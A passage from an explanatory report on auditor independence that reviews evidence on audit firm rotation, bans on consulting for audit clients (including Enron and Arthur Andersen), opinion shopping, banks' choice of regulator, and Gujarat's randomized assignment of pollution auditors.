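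Two pieces of evidence count against the second explanation, although neither is decisive. If fear of a competitor drives the improvement, accounts should get better in an audit firm's last year with a client. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that Italian audit firms charged more and worked harder before a mandatory rotation, but Horton and colleagues found no better reporting in that last year. The Chinese results also count against the explanation, to the extent that the departing partners there expected a colleague, not a competitor, to take over.

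Even if the second explanation is correct, the Italian result may not apply to the current EU rule. The Italian partners' firms could keep a client for at most nine years. A partner whose firm can stay for twenty years or more is in a situation much closer to the American one.

### The first year with a new firm

The main objection to firm rotation is that a new firm starts out knowing little about the company. Gipper and colleagues analysed PCAOB records that include 431 changes of audit firm. In the first year after a change, the new firms spent many more hours on the audit for a lower fee. They were also more likely than usual to report serious weaknesses in a company's financial controls. PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find that the new firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

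Gipper and colleagues attribute both results to unfamiliarity with the client. The reports of weak controls could also reflect a benefit of changing firms, if the old firm had known about the weaknesses and tolerated them. The inspection findings can't be interpreted as a benefit. The new firm may have been more willing to report problems (r) but less able to find them (d).

None of these companies had to change firms, and some may have changed because they were already in trouble. A forced change at a healthy company might go more smoothly. But Horton and colleagues cite an earlier study, Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002), that also found lower audit quality in a firm's first two or three years with a client. If that applied to forced changes, a strict ten-year limit would put 20% to 30% of all audits in those early years. A twenty-year limit would halve that share, but it would also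 halve how often a competitor examined the books.

### Fees and the Big Four

Changing partners costs an audit firm money even when it keeps the client. Gipper and colleagues found that fees fell in a new partner's first year while hours worked rose. Over the rest of the partner's term, fees increased and hours declined. Clients apparently use the change to renegotiate, and a partner without an established relationship finds it harder to ask for more. The drop in fees was larger where local audit firms competed more intensely. When a client changed firms, the first-year discount and the extra work were both greater, and the new firm recovered most of the cost over its first five years.

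DeAngelo described audit firms bidding low to win a client and earning the money back in later years. Forced rotation gives them less time to recover the money. That should make a firm less afraid of losing a client near the end of its term, but it also gives the firm less reason to invest in understanding the company at the start.

Audit costs in the EU rose after the 2014 reform, according to a study for the European Parliament (2019). The increase should not be attributed to rotation alone, because the same reform also required auditors to report on key audit matters, starting with financial years that began in June 2016, when the rotation rule took effect.

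European lawmakers also hoped that firm rotation would reduce the dominance of Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the "Big Four". Every forced change gives smaller firms a chance to bid, but frequent bidding also favours firms that can afford to prepare impressive bids, so rotation could lower or raise concentration. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* (2026) compares companies subject to the rule with unlisted European companies, companies in the United States, and companies in Italy, where the rule was decades old. It concludes that the hoped-for fall in concentration was "limited or absent". Thomadakis (2025), in *A decade of EU audit reform*, likewise reports persistent concentration and a significant decline in the number of auditors and audit firms.

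The European Parliament study found that smaller firms were gaining market share. Both findings could be right, judging by figures from Britain, which was an EU member when the rule took effect. Its audit regulator, the FRC, reports that firms outside the Big Four increased their share of public-interest audits from 22% in 2020 to 40% in 2024. The Big Four still earned 91% of the fees, because the smaller firms had mostly won smaller clients. Among the 350 largest listed companies, the Big Four earned 98% of the fees. Twenty-nine of those companies changed auditor in 2024, all from one Big Four firm to another.

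For a large company, firm rotation mostly means choosing among three remaining candidates, or perhaps only two if one of them sells the company consulting services that the EU bars its auditor from providing. Having so few firms could also weaken the threat of exposure. Firms that regularly take over clients from one another have some reason to be tactful about what they find, since the others will eventually review their work. Tirole's argument about long relationships would apply to them. Whether audit firms actually behave this way is conjecture, and competition for clients gives them an incentive to do the opposite.

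### The European review

The European Commission has reviewed the reform and decided to keep it. In a September 2025 speech, *Closing keynote speech by Commissioner Albuquerque*, the financial services commissioner said stakeholder feedback suggested the rules had improved audit quality, independence and competition (Albuquerque, 2025). She saw no "compelling case for far-reaching changes to our audit rules".

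A study of the reform, summarized in slides by the World Bank (2024), found less favourable feedback. Every category of stakeholder was divided over whether auditors had become more independent. Those who thought so credited rotation and the limits on non-audit services. The slides also described concentration as still very high, with little or no change in recent years. Opinions are weak evidence about a rule meant mainly to reveal things that clients and auditors would prefer to keep quiet.

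The Commission has turned instead to the supervision of auditors, where national regulators differ widely in their powers and resources. It held a consultation in April 2026, according to Forvis Mazars' *Audit supervision* (2026). ECO's *Iniciativa de Bruxelas para reformar supervisão das auditoras europeias será conhecida* (2026) reports that the proposal is due in the first quarter of 2027 and will then need approval from the Council and the European Parliament. The plan does not address how long auditors may serve, but it could still improve the evidence on rotation if it required audit firms to report their adjustments, the measure that revealed an effect in China.

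## Banning auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit

Rotation limits how long an audit firm can collect fees from one client, but not what else the firm may sell to that client. Until the early 2000s, an American audit firm could earn more from advising a company than from auditing it. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have since banned much of this business. Researchers have had trouble finding evidence that these sales make ordinary audits worse, though the idea is plausible and the Enron scandal seems to confirm it.

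### More to lose and more to learn

Consulting income raises B, the benefit of keeping quiet, in the condition p × L > B, because an auditor who objects to a client's accounts risks losing the consulting contracts as well as the audit. Consulting also lets the client punish the auditor more discreetly. A listed American company must announce a change of auditor, which makes investors curious, but it can let a consulting contract lapse without an announcement.

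But consulting may also teach the auditor about the client. A team that redesigns a company's stock-tracking system learns which warehouses keep poor records, and the auditors can then check those warehouses. Researchers call this a knowledge spillover. A ban would remove this spillover, so it could lower d (discovery) while raising r (reporting), as rotation can.

*Non-audit service fees and audit quality* (Lim and Tan, 2008) describes the evidence for knowledge spillovers from other services to audits as mixed, citing a 1993 study of one audit firm's internal billing data that cast doubt on them. An auditor can also get some of the same knowledge in other ways, such as by reading another consulting firm's report.

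### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Houston energy trader, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Fees for other work had first exceeded audit fees in 1999. Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron, which called the combination of internal and external auditing "an integrated audit".

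Some of the advice concerned the transactions that later brought Enron down. Andersen billed $5.7 million for advice on deals that included LJM, a pair of private funds run by Enron's chief financial officer. It also advised on the Raptors, entities that were supposed to protect Enron against losses on its investments but depended on Enron's own shares. Andersen's auditors then had to judge structures that their colleagues had helped design. In 2001 Andersen concluded that the method it had recommended for the Raptors broke accounting rules, and the correction cut Enron's shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion.

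In February 2001 Andersen considered whether to keep Enron as a client. CNN Money (2002) reported that an internal email listed the $100 million in fees Andersen could receive as a primary consideration. The next month Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from overseeing the Enron audit because Enron asked it to. The subcommittee found that Andersen had expressed many misgivings internally while going along with Enron's accounting. In those cases the auditors had discovered the problem and failed to report it, so extra knowledge from consulting was of little use.

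Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, gave a different account at a U.S. House hearing in December 2001. He said only $13 million of the $27 million was for consulting, and most of the rest was for tax work, audit-related work and work that only an auditor could do. He denied that the fees had compromised Andersen's independence. He also testified that Andersen's team had apparently not received important information about the larger of two entities over which Enron had to correct its accounts. If so, Andersen lacked important information even though it worked with Enron every day.

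A ban on all non-audit work would have cut the income at stake from $52 million to $25 million a year. That probably understates the effect on profit, since Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners* describes consulting fees as high-margin. But $25 million is still a lot to lose, and as Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times (2002), "If you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client." Enron could have demanded Bass's removal just as easily if it had bought only an audit.

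### What auditors may no longer sell

In section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, U.S. Congress barred auditors from selling eight kinds of service to the listed companies they audit:

- bookkeeping
- design of financial information systems
- appraisals and valuations
- actuarial work
- internal auditing
- management and human resources functions
- broking, investment advice and investment banking
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit

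The PCAOB can add to the list of banned services. Under section 202, the company's audit committee, a group of its directors, must approve any other service in advance, except for small services that were initially overlooked. Most tax work needs this approval, although the Journal of Accountancy observed that the rules did not make clear when tax services became prohibited.

Committee approval is a weak safeguard if the committee doesn't scrutinize the auditor. Enron's audit committee formally reviewed Andersen's independence every year, but none of the members the subcommittee interviewed had ever called Andersen directly. They were reassured by how much other work Andersen did for Enron, so they would presumably have approved it.

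The ban has not stopped every prohibited sale. In 2019 the SEC alleged that PwC broke the independence rules in nineteen engagements for fifteen listed companies, according to *Auditor Independence* (2024), an article in the Southern California Law Review.

European rules are stricter about tax and add a limit on fees:

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, internal auditing, design of financial systems | Banned | Banned | Banned |
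| Tax advice | Usually allowed with committee approval | Banned, but member states may allow some | Banned |
| Services not on a list | Allowed with committee approval | Allowed with committee approval, up to the cap | Banned unless on a short list of permitted services |
| Cap on fees for permitted services | None | 70% of average audit fees | 70% of average audit fees |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) caps the permitted services an auditor may sell to a company it audits at 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. If a company pays audit fees of €1.0 million, €1.1 million and €1.2 million in three successive years and buys permitted services from its auditor in each of them, the auditor may sell it no more than €770,000 of such services in the fourth year. Services that the law requires don't count toward the cap.

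*Limit on audit firm fees according to EU Regulation No. 537/2014* (2026), guidance from the Polish audit regulator PANA, treats the cap on fees for other services and the list of banned services as one coherent system. The list is probably the stronger restriction. If Enron's audit had cost $25 million in each of three years, the cap would still have allowed $17.5 million of other services, for a total of $42.5 million. The cap also applies only after the auditor has sold other services for three consecutive years, so a year without such sales restarts the count.

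The cap and most of the list stop applying once a firm is no longer the auditor. Under EU firm rotation, an audit firm nearing the end of its term can therefore hope to sell consulting to the same company soon afterwards. That prospect can tempt the firm while it is still the auditor, much as a future job can tempt an official.

In 2020 Britain's FRC also asked the Big Four to separate their audit practices from their other businesses by June 2024. Each firm stays under one owner, but its audit practice has its own accounts and a separate board with independent members. Audit partners' pay should reflect what the audit practice earns, so that a partner has less to gain from helping colleagues sell advice.

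Separation alone would not have been enough at Andersen. Its main consulting arm, later renamed Accenture, won the right to leave in August 2000, according to Auburn University. By Berardino's own count, Andersen still earned $13 million from consulting for Enron that year. A firm that loses one consulting business can build another, so separation needs to accompany a ban on selling other services to audit clients. The British separation is also too recent to provide many years of audits to study.

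### The dispute over ordinary audits

Researchers could not easily study the question until February 2001, when American companies had to start disclosing what they paid their auditors. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used the first disclosures, which covered 3,074 nonfinancial companies according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*. Companies that paid their auditors more for other services had larger unexplained accruals. They were also more likely to match or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, which can be a sign that managers adjusted the figures to reach a target. Companies that paid higher audit fees had smaller unexplained accruals and were less likely to match or narrowly beat forecasts.

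Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) challenged these results. A company that is growing fast or performing unusually well may have large accruals for legitimate reasons, and may also buy a lot of consulting. When they adjusted accruals for performance, their results differed from those of Frankel and colleagues. They also found no significant link between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts, and concluded that the original findings depended on research design choices.

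A study using a different measure also found no support for the ban. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* that auditors who earned more from other services were no less likely to issue going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not survive the year. This is reassuring about distressed companies, where an auditor who gives no warning faces an obvious risk of being sued. It is weaker evidence about companies that look healthy and spend heavily on advice, as Enron did in 2000.

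The most informative of these early studies used restatements, the measure that did best in Rajgopal and colleagues' comparison. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared companies that restated their accounts between 1995 and 2000 with similar companies that did not, and broke down the fees by type of service. Companies that bought more systems design or internal auditing from their auditor did not restate significantly more often, and those that bought more tax services restated less often. Restatements were more common only among companies that bought more unspecified services, which Lim and Tan put at just 4.6% of total fees in the sample.

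The US Congress banned systems design and internal auditing, for which Kinney and colleagues found no harm, and allowed most tax work, which seems to be the right choice on this evidence. The EU and Britain banned tax advice anyway. However, careful companies may prefer to buy tax advice from their auditor, in which case the advice didn't cause the better accounts. The study would also count an audit as good if the auditor had concealed the errors.

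Lim and Tan suspected that the effect of non-audit services depends on whether the auditor specializes in the client's industry, because a specialist has more reputation to protect there and may learn more from consulting. In a sample of 1,692 company-years of financial distress from 2000 and 2001, specialists' clients that bought more non-audit services received more going-concern warnings, while the amount bought made no difference among clients of other auditors. But specialization made no difference to the link between fees and accruals in a sample of 4,943 company-years. The going-concern result suggests that a ban could lead specialists to issue fewer warnings. It doesn't show whether the pattern arises because specialists learn more from consulting or because they have more reputation to lose.

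All these studies depend on how companies label their payments, and the labels can change. According to the Cato Institute's *Can Fee Disclosure Be Trusted*, 37% of companies later raised the amount they reported as audit fees for 2002, by 18% on average, and 7% lowered it. Raising the audit figure lowers the non-audit figure, and a lower non-audit figure looks better to investors worried about independence. New SEC definitions probably explain some of the changes. Even so, Berardino's argument over the $27 million could apply to many companies, and mislabelled fees make a real effect harder to detect.

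### Independence in fact and in appearance

The SEC requires auditors to be independent both in fact and in appearance (Ghosh 2009). Independence in fact is a state of mind free from bias. Independence in appearance is the public's belief that the auditor is objective and has no financial interest that affects the audit. Researchers try to measure independence in fact using accruals, going-concern warnings and restatements. To measure independence in appearance, they use share prices, as Horton and colleagues did in Italy, because a surprisingly good profit figure should move the price less if investors distrust the auditor.

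Lim and Tan describe work by Francis and Ke (2006), who found that investors reacted significantly less to earnings surprises at companies with high non-audit fees. Krishnan, Sami and Zhang (2005) found a similar pattern in each of the three quarters after companies disclosed their fees. In their own sample of 2,935 company-years, Lim and Tan found that investors discounted profits more when the company bought non-audit services from an auditor who was not an industry specialist. Frankel and colleagues found that share prices fell slightly on the day companies disclosed high non-audit fees, but Ashbaugh and colleagues got different results when they tested this.

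The bans therefore have better support as a way to reassure investors than as a way to stop auditors from giving in to clients. Lim and Tan point out that investors may have overreacted. In that case a ban would still make honest accounts more believable, but auditors would lose any useful knowledge they gained from consulting. Lim and Tan also acknowledge that the tests of auditors' actual independence may have been too weak to detect real harm. Enron is a reason to take that possibility seriously, because a practice can contribute to a disaster at one company even if it does no measurable damage at thousands of others.

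### After the bans

More recent work gives the bans a little more support. Biswas, Griffin and Lont, in *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality*, grouped companies in a way meant to reduce errors in measuring fees. They found that, around the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, higher non-audit fees reduced the share of companies receiving going-concern opinions, contrary to what DeFond and colleagues found. Trends in these opinions and in restatements after the act were consistent with better audits. But the act made many other changes at the same time, so these trends can't be attributed to the ban alone.

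*EU Statutory Audit Reform*, a study for the European Parliament by Willekens, Dekeyser and Simac (2019), found that companies bought fewer non-audit services from their auditors after the reform. The drop was greater where those fees had been high relative to the audit fee, and more financial companies bought nothing but the audit. The researchers could not say whether audit quality had improved. The reform achieved its immediate aim of reducing B for the auditors with the most to lose, but the fall in fees does not prove that auditors now report more.

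All of these rules restrict what auditors sell to their clients, but not what clients supply to their auditors. Other American rules limit loans and joint ventures between the two, but an audit firm may generally buy a client's products as an ordinary customer. A client that makes the firm's audit software could offer it a discount or early access, or threaten to withdraw them. An auditor who used an AI developer's own models to audit that developer would have the same dependence, and would also be relying on the developer to help find its own faults.

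## Taking the choice of overseer away from the overseen

A ban on consulting limits what an audit firm can earn from a client, but the client still chooses the firm and can choose another next year. American banks have a similar power, because a bank can change regulators by changing the kind of licence it holds. When the overseen party chooses its overseer, oversight can become lenient even if no one offers or takes a bribe.

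### How choice favours lenient overseers

Suppose 100 companies are split evenly between strict and lenient auditors, all of whom are honest. Each year, 10% of the companies with strict auditors switch to lenient ones, while 4% of those with lenient auditors switch to strict ones. After ten years the strict auditors have 33 clients, and the number eventually settles near 29. The average audit report has become more lenient even though no auditor has changed their standards.

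Overseers who depend on fees also notice who loses clients. A partner who has watched a strict colleague lose two large audits may start giving managers the benefit of the doubt, and a regulator that pays its staff from levies on banks may worry when a big bank talks of leaving. Avoiding such losses is part of B, the benefit of keeping quiet, in the condition p × L > B. But the drift in the example would continue even among auditors who didn't care about fees.

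Companies also leave auditors who are slow, overpriced or ignorant of their industry, so a switch alone proves little. Researchers have to show that companies switch to get a softer report and that they succeed.

### Opinion shopping

Opinion shopping means keeping or replacing an auditor based on who is more likely to give a favourable opinion. Managers have good reason to try it, because share prices tend to fall after an unfavourable opinion and raising capital becomes harder.

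Several American studies concluded that switching auditors to get a better opinion was futile. They compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first, and found that new auditors were generally no more favorable. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, rejected this comparison. A company that changes auditors is often in trouble and may get a bad opinion from anyone. If its chance of a bad opinion is 70% with the old auditor and 50% with a new one, switching helps, but half the companies that switch will still get a bad opinion. The useful comparison is between the new auditor's opinion and the one the company would have received if it had stayed.

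Nobody observes that opinion, so Lennox estimates it in three steps:

1. A statistical model predicts the chance of an unfavourable opinion from the company's previous opinion, its finances and whether it has just changed auditors. The model lets new and retained auditors react differently to the same facts.
2. The model then produces two predictions for every company, one as if it had kept its auditor and one as if it had replaced it.
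3. A separate model tests whether the gap between the two predictions helps to explain which companies actually changed auditors.

Companies are shopping for opinions if they tend to switch auditors when switching improves their chances of a favorable audit opinion, and stay when staying does. In Britain, the difference between a company's chances if it switched and if it stayed was a highly significant predictor of auditor changes. Lennox also found that excluding companies that kept their auditors, as the American studies had done, would have hidden the effect.

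Lennox applied the method to the United States in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (2002), using 828 dismissals of auditors and 18,445 decisions to keep them between 1996 and 1998. He estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of the dismissals, or about 140. These companies dismissed their auditors significantly later in the reporting period than the others. They may have been waiting to see what opinion the old auditor would give, looking for a compliant replacement, or trying to leave the new auditor less time to find problems.

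American companies already had to disclose a change of auditor promptly, along with any recent disagreement, while British companies did not have to notify the London Stock Exchange. Disclosure may have reduced opinion shopping in the United States, but did not stop it.

Audit committees, which are supposed to supervise the hiring and firing of auditors, did not stop opinion shopping either. Lennox found that committees were less likely to approve a dismissal when it looked like opinion shopping, but the dismissals in his sample went ahead anyway. Independent members were also more likely to leave committees that had disapproved, though he could not tell whether managers had pushed them out or they had resigned in protest.

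The estimates can't show whether the new auditors were less willing to report problems (r) or less able to find them (d). Lennox warned in an earlier working paper, *Bankrupcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure* (1998), that compulsory switching could make reports less accurate by bringing in less informed auditors. A company that must replace its audit firm after ten years also still chooses the successor, so it can shop for one that suits it.

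### Later tests

Four accounting researchers led by Jong-Hag Choi studied some 3,560 American companies that had reported losses or negative operating cash flow. They estimated that 57% had shopped for audit opinions, according to the American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019). Of the shoppers, 16% received a going-concern warning, compared with 28% of the others. Among 142 companies that filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the shoppers had received a clean opinion beforehand, compared with 19% of the rest.

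The 57% figure probably overstates how many managers shopped deliberately. A company counted as a shopper if its decision to stay or switch gave it the better chance of avoiding a warning, and a company that never thought about the matter would still make the favourable choice much of the time.

Their evidence on misstatements is harder to dismiss because it doesn't rely on opinions. Shoppers that changed auditors had significantly more misstatements in their accounts than non-shoppers, but shoppers that kept their auditors did not. The researchers suggest that a new auditor can't afford to lose the client because it has start-up costs to recover, which resembles DeAngelo's account of low first-year fees.

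Opinion shopping fell sharply from 2004 to 2006, just after the PCAOB began operating, and then returned to its previous level. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act had made audit committees, rather than managers, responsible for hiring auditors. If moving the decision to a committee of the same company had solved the problem, the improvement should have lasted. The timing is more consistent with a temporary fear of the PCAOB or of another Enron.

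Companies also shop for favourable opinions on their financial controls, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016) adapted Lennox's method to these opinions in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*. The sample covered 11,361 company-years between 2005 and 2011, according to NYSSCPA, a society of accountants in New York. They found that companies shopped successfully, mostly where audit firms competed hard for clients. This complicates the case for more competition in auditing, which European lawmakers wanted when they imposed firm rotation. With more audit firms to choose from, a company is more likely to find an agreeable one, at least while it chooses its own auditor.

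A company may also be able to shop within a single audit firm by getting a different partner. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found successful shopping in Spain when companies changed firms but none when they changed partners, although an earlier study had found it at the partner level in China. Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* describes research in which companies that moved to another office of the same firm received better going-concern opinions, but seemed to want a larger office with relevant expertise more than they wanted to hide bad news.

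### How a bank chooses its regulator

An American bank needs a charter, the licence that allows it to operate, and the charter determines who supervises it:

| Charter | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| National bank | OCC |
| State bank that belongs to the Federal Reserve System | State regulator and the Federal Reserve, in alternation |
| Other state bank | State regulator and the FDIC, in alternation |
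| Federal savings institution, or "thrift" | Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) until 2011, then the OCC |

A bank can change supervisors by converting its charter, merging with a bank that has a different one, or moving to another state. JPMorgan Chase and its predecessor switched their main bank from a national charter to a state one and later back.

Defenders of letting banks choose their regulator argue that competition between regulators restrains a tyrannical one, trims unnecessary rules and makes political interference harder. Critics expect regulators to loosen their standards to attract banks, and often cite the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). In March 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved its bank from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the OTS by replacing its national bank charter with a thrift charter. The OTS also supervised Washington Mutual, whose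 collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. A congressional investigation blamed that failure largely on delayed corrective action, which it traced to inconsistent oversight by the OTS and the FDIC.

Two bad cases don't show that regulators differ systematically, and neither would a simple comparison of their banks. If banks under one regulator fail more often, that regulator may be soft, or risky banks may have chosen it. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) cites work by Rosen and by Rezende suggesting that banks do look for softer regulators.

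### When two regulators grade the same bank

The Riegle Act of 1994, which Congress passed to cut red tape, gave Agarwal and colleagues a way around the problem. Since then, state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months. The schedule is fixed in advance, so a bank can't ask for the state examiner in a bad year. Over many banks and examinations, the two supervisors should see equally healthy banks, so any lasting difference in grades should come from the supervisors.

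Each examination produces a CAMELS rating, which grades a bank on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. In the 2013 version of *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues), the gap was largest for the management grade, which leaves the most room for judgement. State supervisors also upgraded banks more often, partly undoing the federal downgrades. This last result seems less settled than the main one, because the 2012 version reported that state supervisors did not systematically overturn federal decisions.

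Under federal supervision, the banks also reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits, which suggests they had to admit to losses that state examiners had let pass. Some of these changes began shortly before a federal examination was due, so federal examiners saw banks that had already made some of the corrections. The true gap in strictness is therefore probably larger than the measured one.

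Strict supervision isn't necessarily good supervision, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the costs of leniency. They found that states with more lenient regulators had more bank failures, and that more of their banks failed to repay government money from the financial crisis. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of ratings, because they also found that state regulators became more lenient when the local economy was weak, and weak economies make banks fail whoever examines them. A more persuasive result is that the gap between federal and state ratings at an individual bank predicted whether that bank later got into severe trouble.

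### Do regulators go easy to keep the fees?

State-chartered banks pay examination fees to their state regulators but not to their federal ones, and larger banks pay more. A state regulator therefore loses income when a bank leaves. The 2012 version of the study found that the gap between federal and state supervisors grew with the size of the bank, as one would expect if states wanted to keep the banks that pay the most. Agarwal and colleagues called this evidence suggestive. A state may also be lenient with a large bank because it employs and lends to many people, or because the state's examiners lack the skills to challenge it.

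The 2013 version puts more weight on these other explanations. Local unemployment best explained the leniency, which suggests that state regulators were soft on banks out of concern for their local economies. Shortages of money and skilled staff also mattered. The researchers found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the idea that supervisors went easy on banks in the hope of jobs.

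The ratings show that the choice of regulator matters, but not that competition for banks made the states lenient. Competition and leniency could still reinforce each other, since banks can seek out a lenient state whatever the reason for its leniency. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' decisions to enter or relocate to a state were related to how lenient its regulator was.

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, abolished the OTS and generally bars a bank from changing its charter while it is under a formal enforcement order. This stops a troubled bank from switching regulators at the last moment, but a bank that foresees trouble can still leave before its regulator issues an order, and a lenient regulator may never issue one.

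Alternation is a partial remedy, because a state bank can't avoid federal examiners for long, even if its state regulator is friendly. But before 1994 many of these banks faced both supervisors in every period, and the 2013 study found that supervision became significantly more lenient when the supervisors began taking turns. The lenient overseer still conducted half of the examinations and could use them to soften the results of the other half.

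### Assigning pollution auditors at random in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat went further and took the choice of auditor away from factories entirely. Since 1996 the state's more polluting factories have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which was run with the board's help. The sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories.

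The old system had several insulation rules. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, each audit team could take at most 15 plants a year, and the board could revoke a dishonest auditor's licence. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, when an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the required measurements.

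The researchers randomly put about half the plants into a new scheme for 2009 and 2010, with these changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
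- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. The comparison showed that auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Their readings also clustered just under it, where they would attract little attention. The pattern was clearest for airborne particles, for which the table gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit:

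| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings by the colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants in the new scheme | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the scheme cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked for plants inside and outside the scheme at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants that could not drop them. The result therefore can't be due to better auditors joining the scheme.

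About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting the influence of the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, since the plants had a record of violations.

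The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Honest reports reduced pollution only among the worst polluters, which were the plants the board was likely to punish. After readings more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off a plant's power more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings up to 1.5 times the limit.

Plants could still avoid an honest audit by not submitting a report. About 30% filed none in a given year, with or without the scheme. Duflo and colleagues suspect that these included some of the most polluting plants.

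### Which part of the scheme worked?

The experiment tested all the reforms together, so its results don't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. The reforms affect different terms in the condition p × L > B. Random assignment and central payment lower B, because the plant can no longer reward a lenient report by hiring the auditor again. Repeat measurements raise p. Higher pay raises L because the auditor has more to lose, and it probably also raises discovery (d) because it covers the cost of taking samples.

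Reported pollution at plants in the scheme fell through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, while plants in the comparison group showed no such jump. This suggests that the bonus made reports more honest, but the researchers did not randomize it, and anything else that affected only the scheme's plants at the start of 2010 could have produced the same pattern. They also found tentative signs that repeat measurements improved accuracy on their own, since auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system after learning that colleges might check those plants too.

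Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would have much effect separately. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor caught by a repeat measurement might lose some income but would keep a valuable reputation for leniency. If nobody checked the readings, an assigned auditor could keep the higher fee, take no samples and accept a payment from the plant as well. This reasoning is plausible, but it leaves open whether a regulator that can afford only one change should start with assignment.

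The scheme ran for two years, and its success might fade. For example, the engineering colleges could start colluding with the auditors they check, which would remove the main source of p. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, but they describe these numbers as far from definitive.

### Could someone else assign company auditors?

Company auditors take longer to become useful than pollution auditors, who can take a water sample on their first day, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning company auditors for more than one year at a time. A public body could, for instance, assign an audit firm for a fixed term of several years. This would prevent companies from shopping for auditors without requiring them to change auditors more often than rotation rules already do.

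Repeat measurements are also harder to use in financial auditing, because two honest accountants can disagree about the value of an acquired business, while two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar results. Paying auditors for agreeing with a second opinion might lead them to predict that opinion instead of forming their own.

Assignment protects audit firms from losing clients for being strict, but it also stops them from winning clients through good work, so whoever makes the assignments has to notice poor work and act on it. That gives the assigning body considerable power and makes it a natural target for lobbying by audit firms and their clients. A lottery helps because nobody can lobby for a particular result, but someone still has to decide which firms may enter. In Gujarat, all certified auditors of the relevant class could apply, and the board decided who was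 certified.

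## Replacing self-regulation of auditors with independent boards

In the Gujarat scheme, engineers from outside the audit trade checked the auditors' readings. American company auditors faced no comparable inspections until 2003. Before then, audit firms checked one another.

### Peer review before 2002

In 1977, as Congress threatened to regulate auditors, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), their professional body, set up a system of peer review. Every three years, each member firm with listed clients hired another audit firm to read a sample of its files and judge its quality controls. The firm under review chose and paid the reviewer, and reviewers skipped audits that had led to lawsuits. The Public Oversight Board, most of whose members came from outside the profession, supervised the reviews and was funded by the audit firms.

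This arrangement made both the reviewers and their supervisor depend on the firms they checked. In 2000 the SEC wanted the Public Oversight Board to examine whether large firms were obeying the independence rules, but the AICPA's section for firms with listed clients refused to pay for it. Reviewers also had reason to be lenient with rivals that might later review them. Around the end of 2001, just after Enron's bankruptcy, Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review. The Public Oversight Board voted to dissolve itself in January 2002, after the SEC's chairman discussed a replacement with the profession without consulting the board.

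Peer review produced some useful information. Hilary and Lennox (2005) found that audit firms gained clients after a clean review and lost them after a critical one. But the critical reviews went to smaller firms, while the largest firms, which audited most of the stock market, kept passing.

### How the PCAOB works

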